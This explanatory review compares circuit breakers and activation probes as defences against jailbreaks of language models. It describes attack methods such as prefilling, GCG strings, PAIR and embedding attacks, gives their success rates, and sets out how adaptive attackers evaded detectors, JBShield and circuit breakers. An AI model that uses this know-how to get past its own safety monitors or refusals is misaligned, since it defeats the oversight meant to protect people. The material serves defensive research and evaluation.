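# Circuit breakers versus probe-based detection as defences against adversarial attacks on language models

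## What are the two defences, and what are they meant to stop?

Circuit breakers and probes are two defences for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both are meant to stop a model from giving a harmful answer when someone has deliberately tricked it into one. Both work on the numbers the model computes while it processes text, whereas ordinary filters check the text itself. To build in a circuit breaker, developers retrain the model so that the internal processing behind a harmful answer breaks down before the answer comes out. A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, without changing the model. If the probe classifies them as harmful, the system stops the answer.

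A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who takes a prompt P that asks for something forbidden and submits an altered version, P′, to get an on-topic answer to P. They counted a refusal as a win for the defender, an on-topic answer as a win for the attacker, and anything else as unclear, such as an explanation of bath bombs when the question was about bombs. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so an attack could count as successful even if the answer was useless. Their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models at the time.

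### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers usually start with refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines harmful requests. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why this fails. The first is competing objectives. The same model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model gains its abilities from a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training covers, so it can understand some forms of input that it was never trained to refuse. Researchers still use these explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually.

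In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their raw versions, which had no safety training. They went through harmful answers token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit) and found that the two versions differed mostly over the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers forced the raw Llama-2 model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

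Their explanation is that training rarely affects the later tokens. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. A model trained with rewards on its own outputs almost always opens with a refusal, so it is almost never penalised for what it would write after a different opening. Anyone who can get the model past its first few words without a refusal can therefore still get harmful text from it.

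These measurements come from 7-billion-parameter models and require comparison with the raw model, which the makers of closed models do not publish. Even so, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the diagnosed weakness as a known property of current models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists later findings that safety behaviour is also concentrated inside the network, in one case within about 50 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) of Llama models. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) concludes that safety training should link the recognition of harm to recovery at any point in the answer. Circuit breakers and probes both attempt something similar.

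### Activations: reading them and controlling them

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for that token, a list of often thousands of numbers. These vectors are called activations, or representations. A text of n tokens gives n vectors of length d at any chosen layer, in the notation of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The model already computes these vectors to choose its next token, so a defence that uses them can add little computation.

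Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, distinguished between reading a model's activations and controlling them. They ran a model on pairs of texts that differed in a single concept, such as honesty, and extracted the main direction of difference between the activations, a vector v. In reading, the dot product R·v, where R is the activation a new text produces, indicates how strongly the concept is present. In control, R is replaced with R + v or R − v to shift the model's behaviour. A developer can also get control by fine-tuning the model's weights so that the activations change without any intervention at run time. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) chose its name for the field partly to include control by fine-tuning.

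Surveys such as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) present reading and control as successive steps, in which one first locates a concept and then uses it to steer the model. A probe only reads, while a circuit breaker controls the model by changing its weights. The best-known circuit breaker comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. Its method, representation rerouting (RR), trains the model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original direction.

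As the 2023 paper pointed out, reading establishes only a correlation. A classifier can score well by detecting something that often accompanies harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for example, a probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.866 against 0.643, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it was largely a topic detector. A probe on a middle layer of the same model did much better at detecting harm, scoring 0.933.

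### One request, three systems

Suppose a user asks for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house, one of the test requests Qi and colleagues used. A model with only refusal training will normally decline. If the user wraps the request in a jailbreak that works, the model opens with a compliant phrase, each further token follows naturally from the last, and the user gets the instructions.

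A model with a circuit breaker still refuses the plain request, because the retraining aims to preserve existing refusals. The jailbroken request still gets past the refusal. But once the model's processing starts to resemble the processing behind harmful answers, its activations shift away from that pattern and the text degenerates. Zou and colleagues describe how a model under attack commonly begins on harmful content, then switches to meaningless output before it reveals anything. In other cases the user sees nonsense from the start.

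A probe doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the model would still write out the instructions if nothing intervened. The probe scores the model's activations as they arrive. In harmfulness probing (HP), the version that Zou and colleagues tested, the system halts as soon as any response token's score crosses a threshold, and it replaces the answer with a polite refusal. Other probes, such as those that Kramár and colleagues studied at Google DeepMind, check only the user's input, and they lead to the same kind of refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) prefers detection at this stage because the model has not yet produced anything unsafe.

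The three cases also differ in where the defence sits. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into model-level ones, which alter the model, and system-level ones, which add something around it. A circuit breaker is model-level, while a probe is system-level even though it takes its data from inside the model. This matters once people outside the developer can download the weights, because they can run the model without the probe, whereas the circuit breaker is part of the weights.

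### Measuring success and its price

The attacker's side of the ledger is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a target model f, an attack g and a harmful behaviour y as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),y)$$

where x₁ to x_N are the prompts that the attack produces, f_T(x_i) is the model's answer cut off at T tokens, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The cut-off looks like a detail, but with the cruder judges of earlier papers it could move the ASR by up to 30%, which made figures from different papers close to incomparable. HarmBench fixes T at 512.

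Much of the research on this subject uses the HarmBench test set. It contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. Of these, 400 are text-only and 110 involve an image. Developers may tune attacks and defences on 100 of the behaviours and must reserve the other 410 for testing. A language model judges the results for most behaviours, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that it agrees with human judgement about as well as GPT-4 does. Several of HarmBench's creators, including Zou, also worked on the circuit-breaker paper.

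A defence that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of the defence's effect on harmless use. For a detector, that measure is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs or exchanges that it wrongly flags or blocks. A circuit breaker flags nothing, so testers look at over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, whether by the model itself or by a detector. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and for models with circuit breakers they also checked how improbable the text was, since a garbled answer contains no such phrases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any added defence refused 2.2% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of 2024, refused 20.6%. Anthropic's later paper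 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sets a far stricter standard, comparing detectors at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

Such percentages depend on the traffic as much as on the detector. With one fixed threshold, the middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 1.8% of the harmless text used to set that threshold, 15% of a set of prompts built to provoke over-refusal, and 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. Reducing over-refusal does not always bring an equal loss of safety. *FalseReject* (2025) trained models to reason about context in order to reduce over-refusal, and reports that their resistance to jailbreaks improved.

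### What the attacker can see and do

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. Access varies most between tests. At the lowest level, which Wei and colleagues assumed, the attacker has only a chat window and sees the answer or the refusal. At the next level, the attacker also sees scores, such as the probabilities behind an output, and can tell whether a failed attempt came close. The US standards institute NIST (2025), writing about attacks on the privacy of machine-learning models, uses "black-box" for both levels and "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters.

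An attacker with full access to a model's weights can do much more than one who can only write prompts. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates to its weights raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Tests of circuit breakers and probes mostly leave the weights alone and draw on five kinds of attack. The table gives the ASR that Zou and colleagues measured for each against two small open models with no defence beyond their ordinary training. (An input embedding is the vector into which a model first converts a token.)

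| Attack | What the attacker needs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the plain request | Chat | 12.4% | 57.8% |
| Prompts written by people | Chat | 8.3% | 77.4% |
| Prompts written by another model (PAIR) | Chat | 18.7% | 69.5% |
| Optimised strings of characters (GCG) | Weights, to compute the string | 44.5% | 88.7% |
| Prefilled answers | Control over how the answer begins | 84.9% | 95.0% |
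| Altered input embeddings | Weights | 80.4% | 92.1% |

Human-written jailbreaks did worse against Llama-3 than no jailbreak, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on the well-known ones. Prefilling, which needs no computation, did best against both models, as expected from the findings on shallow training. Some companies offered prefilling as a feature in 2024, so attackers did not always need the model's weights to use it.

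### The question in dispute

Zou and colleagues argue for building the defence into the model rather than attaching a detector to it. They assume that the internal states behind a harmful answer are much the same whichever prompt led to them. A defence that disrupts those states therefore does not need a catalogue of attacks, and it adds no computation when the model runs.

The case for a detector can start from the same premise. If harmful processing is distinct enough for retraining to target, a small classifier should be able to find it too. The operator can then adjust the threshold or replace the classifier without changing the model, so there is no risk of damaging the model's other abilities. The extra computation is slight, and Google has already put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The disagreement is over whether disrupting the activations gives any protection that a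 detector with the same error rate on harmless requests would not.

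## What happened to earlier attempts to detect adversarial inputs?

Much of the distrust of detectors comes from research on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed set. In 2013 two research groups showed that an attacker can make a network mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

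Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label adversarially altered pictures correctly, and mostly failed. Around 2016, some of them turned to detecting altered pictures and refusing to classify them. This looked easier because a detector only has to separate altered pictures from untouched ones, without establishing that an altered picture of a cat shows a cat.

### The first detectors and their signals

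Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a weighted sum of standard patterns, ranked by how much of the variation in the data each accounts for. Adversarial pictures had abnormal weights on the low-ranked patterns. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated how close a picture's activations in the network's last hidden layer were to those of training pictures with the same label. They also switched off random parts of the network (dropout) and measured how much its predictions varied. Their detector scored 0.9 or more in some cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

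The earlier design closest to a modern probe came from Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained an image classifier as usual, made an adversarial version of every training image, and froze the classifier's weights. Then they attached a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers and trained that network to output the probability that the input was adversarial. A harmfulness probe has much the same structure, but its training data is text labelled as harmful or harmless instead of images labelled as altered or unaltered.

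The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the best layer for Metzen's detector depended on the attack, and that none of the detectors worked against all attacks. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes a similar detector that missed alterations smaller than those in its training data.

### Ten detectors, tested again

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who did not know that a detector existed, one who knew the detector's exact parameters, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but had no access to the trained detector. They worked mainly with two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The table shows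 their results for five of the detectors. Distortion is the average distance between the original picture and the altered one, so extra distortion is how much more the attacker had to alter the picture because of the detector.

| Signal | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A second network's output on the pixels | MNIST: detector caught 98%. CIFAR-10: 70%, at a 40% FPR | Success every time, for about 10% more distortion on MNIST and under 5% more on CIFAR-10 |
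| A small network on an inner layer (Metzen's design) | CIFAR-10: detector caught 81%, at a 28% FPR | Complete success, for 34% more distortion |
| Weight on low-ranked patterns | Effective on MNIST, useless on CIFAR-10 | Success on MNIST |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Effective on MNIST, useless on CIFAR-10 | Success on MNIST, for 86% more distortion |
| Disagreement under dropout | Detector caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, for 80% more distortion on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |

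Even with the fivefold increase in the last row, the CIFAR-10 images were still indistinguishable from the originals by eye. Of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that five added no robustness against the informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

The original papers reported much better results, largely because they used weak attacks. Metzen's detector caught 99% of the simple attacks it was built for. Against a stronger attack that still wasn't designed to evade it, the rate fell to the 81% in the table, with a false positive rate too high for practical use.

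Some of the signals turned out to be artifacts of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a digit are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks changed them. The method found nothing on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border. The density signal was even reversed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their assigned label than the originals did.

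Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They realised they had chosen a poor objective for the attack, and with a new one their success rate rose to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of Metzen's detector on different data and attacked the copy, 84% of the resulting images also got past the original, and 98% did when they allowed more distortion. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined several weak detectors and found the combination hardly more resistant than its individual members when an attacker targeted the whole set.

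Carlini and Wagner advised later authors to publish their code (the code for seven of the ten detectors was unpublished) and to report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. They point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it raises no false alarms, or useless if it flags many ordinary pictures.

### Stricter tests, and the same result

The next re-evaluation, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences of several kinds that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to the attacker, but adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around six of the seven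 completely and one partly. The nine included one detector, which failed even against an attacker who did not know about it. Its developers said privately that they had not meant it as a defence.

The paper also set out rules for testing that researchers on language models still follow:

- The authors of a defence should state a threat model, and it should at least let the attacker know the design and training method and send queries.
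- They should make claims specific enough for others to test, with a number, a distance and a level of access.
- They should try an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it.

Limiting the attacker's computing time doesn't count as a defence under these rules. Slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make the defence more robust. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if it survives all of them, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

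Two years later, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from major conferences to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented all of them. The defences' developers confirmed the results for twelve. One detector, which relied on adversarial pictures being less stable under random noise, had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged ordinary pictures. A second, similar detector also fell to 0%.

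A third defence held up better. Its makers had trained its detectors on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack cut the accuracy of one version from the claimed 30% to 11%, and of the other from the claimed 55% to 37%.

They argued that defenders tended to reuse an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence, or to build one so complicated that it failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. They concluded that no automatic tool can evaluate defences adequately, and that a person has to study each one and find its weakest part. A good evaluation therefore takes a lot of work, and someone reading a single paper can't be sure whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

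### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

All these detectors may have failed because the task itself was harder than it looked, rather than because their designers were unlucky or careless. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone who has a robust detector can turn it into a classifier that is robust over half the distance.

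In his setting a detector f is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means "reject". Distance is measured by a metric d, and the attacker may move an input by at most ε. The detector is robust on an input x with true label y if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon .$$

A robust detector must therefore label the clean input correctly, which rules out rejecting everything, and must either correctly label or reject every altered version within distance ε. Suppose a detector errs on a share α of clean inputs and fails to be robust on a share β of inputs. The theorem states that one can then build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that errs on at most a share α of clean inputs and fails to be robust at distance ε/2 on at most a share β of inputs.

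The classifier works as follows. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, run the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, output its label. If it rejects x̂, search all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that point. (If there is none, guess.)

To see why the label is right, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean input x with label y, and the attacker moves x to some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2.

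1. The search always finds something. The clean input x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts x, because robustness requires it to label x correctly.
2. The search may of course stop at some other accepted point x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so x′ is still within ε of the clean input.
3. Within that distance the detector outputs only y or ⊥. It did not reject x′, so its label for x′ is y.

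If the detector accepts x̂ immediately, step 3 applies to x̂ itself. The new classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector was robust, which gives the bound β. On clean inputs, the new classifier returns the detector's label whenever the detector outputs one, which gives the bound α.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by replacing the damaged message with the nearest valid one.

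The classifier exists in theory, but nobody could run it because its search is too large. A neural network's output varies irregularly across inputs, so the only known way to reliably find an accepted input, or show that none exists, is to try them all. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may shift each by 8 steps of brightness out of 255, the classifier has to search shifts of up to 4 steps either way, or nine values per number. That makes 9³⁰⁷² pictures, a figure with more than 2,900 digits.

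Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the construction needs no new training data, and the limited evidence available suggested that robust classifiers are held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. If so, a claim of a very robust detector should be as surprising as a claim of a classifier robust at half the distance. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations of size 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Either the detector was an unacknowledged breakthrough or the attacks used to test it were too weak. The theorem can't show which, but later attacks did break several of the 14.

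Defences with mathematical guarantees provide better support, because weak attacks cannot inflate their reported accuracy. Among these defences, the best detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at distance 8/255, and the best classifier had 39% at half that distance. With the detector at 16/255 and the classifier at 8/255, the figures were 32% and 33%.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an inefficient detector robust at ε. His proof needs a point halfway between the clean input and the altered one. Such a point always exists in the space of images but not in every metric space, so this half of the equivalence is slightly less general than his statement, which allows an "arbitrary metric".

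### Filters, guard models and hidden states

The first defences of this type for language models took aim at the optimised strings of characters produced by the GCG attack, which look like gibberish. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is under some reference language model. For a text of n tokens t₁ to t_n,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

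and a value of 50 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 50 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any prompt above a threshold. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, review these filters and conclude that they work against attacks that leave such a trace in the text, and that an attacker can avoid them by writing fluent jailbreaks. Many attackers would do so without trying, since jailbreaks written by people or by another model are ordinary prose. Like the blank border of an MNIST digit, high perplexity was a feature of the attacks people happened to be using.

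A guard model is a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, is fine-tuned on a list of harm categories and can check both prompts and answers. ShieldGemma and WildGuard followed. Derya and Sunar object that these models learn from the surface of the text, so they cannot detect a string that is meaningless to a reader but still changes the target model's behaviour. This objection is strong when the guard checks only the prompt, but a guard that checks the answer can classify the harmful text directly.

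Other researchers returned to using the model's internal states to detect attacks. HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusal. JBShield extracts two directions, one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and one that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts, and flags a prompt only if it scores high on both. JBShield reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including against GCG attacks modified to weaken the signal of harm.

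Derya and Sunar designed an attack for JBShield that had an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations on Llama-3-8B, and 53.4% in the best one. Against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour, the success rate was up to 30.7%. The detector required two signals at once, so an attacker could evade it by suppressing either one, and recalibrating it on more examples did not fix this. This closely resembles what happened in 2020, including the fact that the defence's designers had run their own adaptive test.

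Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions and flags unusual combinations. Their own best attack on it, which used full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. Given the record so far, the 7% doesn't deserve much weight until somebody else has attacked the detector. Still, attackers who knew the defence had succeeded more often against almost all of the image detectors.

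### Does the old lesson carry over?

One reason to doubt it is that the earlier detectors had a different task. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones, so a detector could only look for the side effects of particular attacks. Harmful answers do differ intrinsically from harmless ones. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whichever prompt produced them, and an attacker can't remove the danger without making the answer useless to them.

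Tramèr's theorem shows that giving a classifier the option to reject inputs helps little. A harmfulness detector does not rely on that option, because sorting text into harmful and harmless is already classification. The theorem therefore does not prove that such detectors must fail, but they still face the problem of robust classification, which led researchers to try detection.

The distances don't transfer well either. With a metric on prompts, such as the number of edits that turn one into another, the theorem holds for small edits, but a jailbreaker can write any prompt. Once ε is large enough for the neighbourhood of a harmful prompt to include harmless ones, no detector can be robust on the harmful prompt and correct on the harmless ones, so there is no such detector for the theorem to apply to. Tramèr notes a related limit for stickers an attacker places on a picture, because the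 usual measure of their size violates the triangle inequality.

A deeper difference is that an attacker can fully match the internal features of an ordinary input and still succeed against an image classifier, but not against a model that writes text. Several of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used in 2020 produced pictures whose internal features matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Any detector working from those features then gives the same result as for the ordinary picture. The attack still succeeds, because its whole aim was to make the network treat, for example, a cat as a dog. In a language model, if the activations at some layer match those of a harmless answer at every token, the later layers compute the same output, and the attacker gets the harmless answer. Derya and Sunar make a similar argument for their own detector, where the attacker has to suppress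 the model's refusal while keeping the profile of a harmless prompt.

Detectors are vulnerable because none of them compares everything. A simple probe reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a single score, so an attacker only has to make that score look normal while the remaining dimensions carry the content. The later section on informed attackers covers how far this has worked against probes. Having to meet both conditions at once gives little protection. Attackers on image classifiers also had to fool the classifier and the detector together, and with Metzen's design they only had to increase an invisible distortion by 34% to do so.

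Length might also help the defender. An image classifier makes one decision per image, while a detector can check every token of a harmful answer, which can run to hundreds of tokens. If the detector had an independent 1% chance of flagging each token, a harmful answer of 512 tokens, the length at which HarmBench cuts answers off, would escape only 0.6% of the time. But false alarms accumulate too, and a false alarm rate of one token in 10,000 would stop 5% of harmless answers of that length. The tokens are also not independent, since a prompt that shifts the model's activations in the right way may lower the detector's score on all of them together.

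Any wrong label can count as a success against an image classifier, whereas someone who wants working instructions from a language model needs hundreds of tokens to be coherent and correct. A detector therefore does some good, even when it flags nothing, if evading it makes the model less competent. Studies that count any on-topic answer as a success, as Wei and colleagues did in *Jailbroken*, would miss this effect. However, attackers on image classifiers had to keep their changes invisible, a restriction that jailbreakers don't face.

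This history does not favour circuit breakers over probes. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues and then Tramèr and colleagues broke changed the network, its training or its inputs rather than detecting attacks, and they also failed because nobody had attacked them hard enough before publication. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) places circuit breakers in this line of over-optimistic evaluations. With full access to the model, Schwinn and Geisler got past circuit breakers every time, although they caution that findings from images may not transfer directly. Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacks, has the best record. Two of the nine defences in the 2018 study were essentially forms of it, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. Adding adversarial training to a defence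 that hid the gradient did not improve on it. The accuracy of one such combination fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

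## How does a circuit breaker work?

Adversarial training needs examples of attacks and tends to protect best against those attacks. Representation rerouting (RR), the method of Zou and colleagues, needs only examples of the harmful text an attacker wants.

### Two models and two sets of text

Training starts with two copies of the same model. One stays frozen so that the developer can compute the original model's activations on any text. The developer trains the other with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and adds small trainable matrices called adapters. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. B conventionally starts as all zeros, so the two models are identical at first. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million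 numbers, whereas a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows contain about 131,000 in total. Zou and colleagues used adapters because they made training more stable than changing the weights directly and preserved more of the model's ordinary behaviour.

The developer then needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful material. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers across many categories, and discarded any worded too much like a HarmBench test item. The retain set contains text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Theirs combined UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too readily. For Llama-3, which already refused most harmful requests, they also added examples of refusals so that training wouldn't damage this behaviour.

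Llama-3's refusals caused a second difficulty. If the training text contains a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request may put the model into the state that leads to a refusal. Training would then disrupt that state instead of the one that produces harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers with the request removed. The model then processes the answer as though it were already partway through writing it, much as it would after a successful jailbreak.

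Where the harmful examples included a user's text, the researchers trained on both that text and the answer, and reported that this made the model more robust. Training on the user's text may also help explain why a circuit breaker sometimes acts before the model has written anything.

### The two losses

At each training step, both models process a batch from each set. Let r(x) be the original model's activation on a text x, and r′(x) the activation of the model in training. For harmful text x_s, the rerouting loss is

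$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{r(x_s)\cdot r'(x_s)}{\lVert r(x_s)\rVert_2\,\lVert r'(x_s)\rVert_2}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. For text x_r from the retain set, the loss is the ordinary straight-line distance, or L2 distance, between the two activations:

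$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r(x_r) - r'(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

At step t of T, training adjusts the adapters to reduce the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r ,$$

where α is a constant that the developer chooses.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). The table gives the rerouting loss for several new activations, and the retain loss each would have if the text came from the retain set.

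| New activation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8), same direction but twice as long | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (4, −3), at right angles | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4), opposite | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss depends only on the direction of a harmful activation, so making the vector longer doesn't reduce the loss. Once the vector is at a right angle to its original direction, the loss is zero and doesn't push it any further.

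For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The weight on the rerouting loss therefore falls from 10 to 7.5 at step 75 and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Starting the retain loss with no weight does little harm because the two models are identical at that point, so the retain loss is zero, while the rerouting loss is at its maximum. Training first disrupts the harmful activations, then increasingly repairs any damage this does to the model's processing of ordinary text.

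They computed the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every linear module in layers 0 to 20. For Mistral-7B, they set α to 5 and kept the other settings the same. Training took about 20 minutes on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor. The layers above 20 have no adapters. On harmful text, they receive activations unlike any they received before, which is probably why the output turns into nonsense.

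The rerouting loss doesn't specify where a harmful activation should go. In a 4,096-dimensional space, there are 4,095 mutually perpendicular directions at right angles to any vector, and all of them satisfy the loss equally well. Zou and colleagues mention sending harmful activations towards a refusal, or towards the token that ends an answer, but they left this to future work. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a predefined refusal direction, which is wrong for RR.

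Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-Boundary* that most harmful activations end up near those of refusals, because the retain set contains refusals to the same kinds of request. This is plausible for harmful requests made without an attack, which a circuit-broken Llama-3 still refuses coherently. It fits less well with the gibberish that Zou and colleagues describe when the model is under attack.

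### From steering and unlearning to rerouting

The 2023 work on representation engineering included low-rank representation adaptation, a way to train a model with losses on its activations. RR uses the same procedure with a new loss and new data. Its closer predecessor is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024 to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, for example about biological weapons.

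RMU also uses two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. With λ as the weight between the two parts, the objective given in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

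Here M_θ(t) is the activation at token t of the model being trained, M_ref(t) is that of the frozen original, and L_x is the number of tokens in the text. The developer draws the random unit vector u once, and c is a large number. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same point, c·u, and doesn't include the original model's activation on that text.

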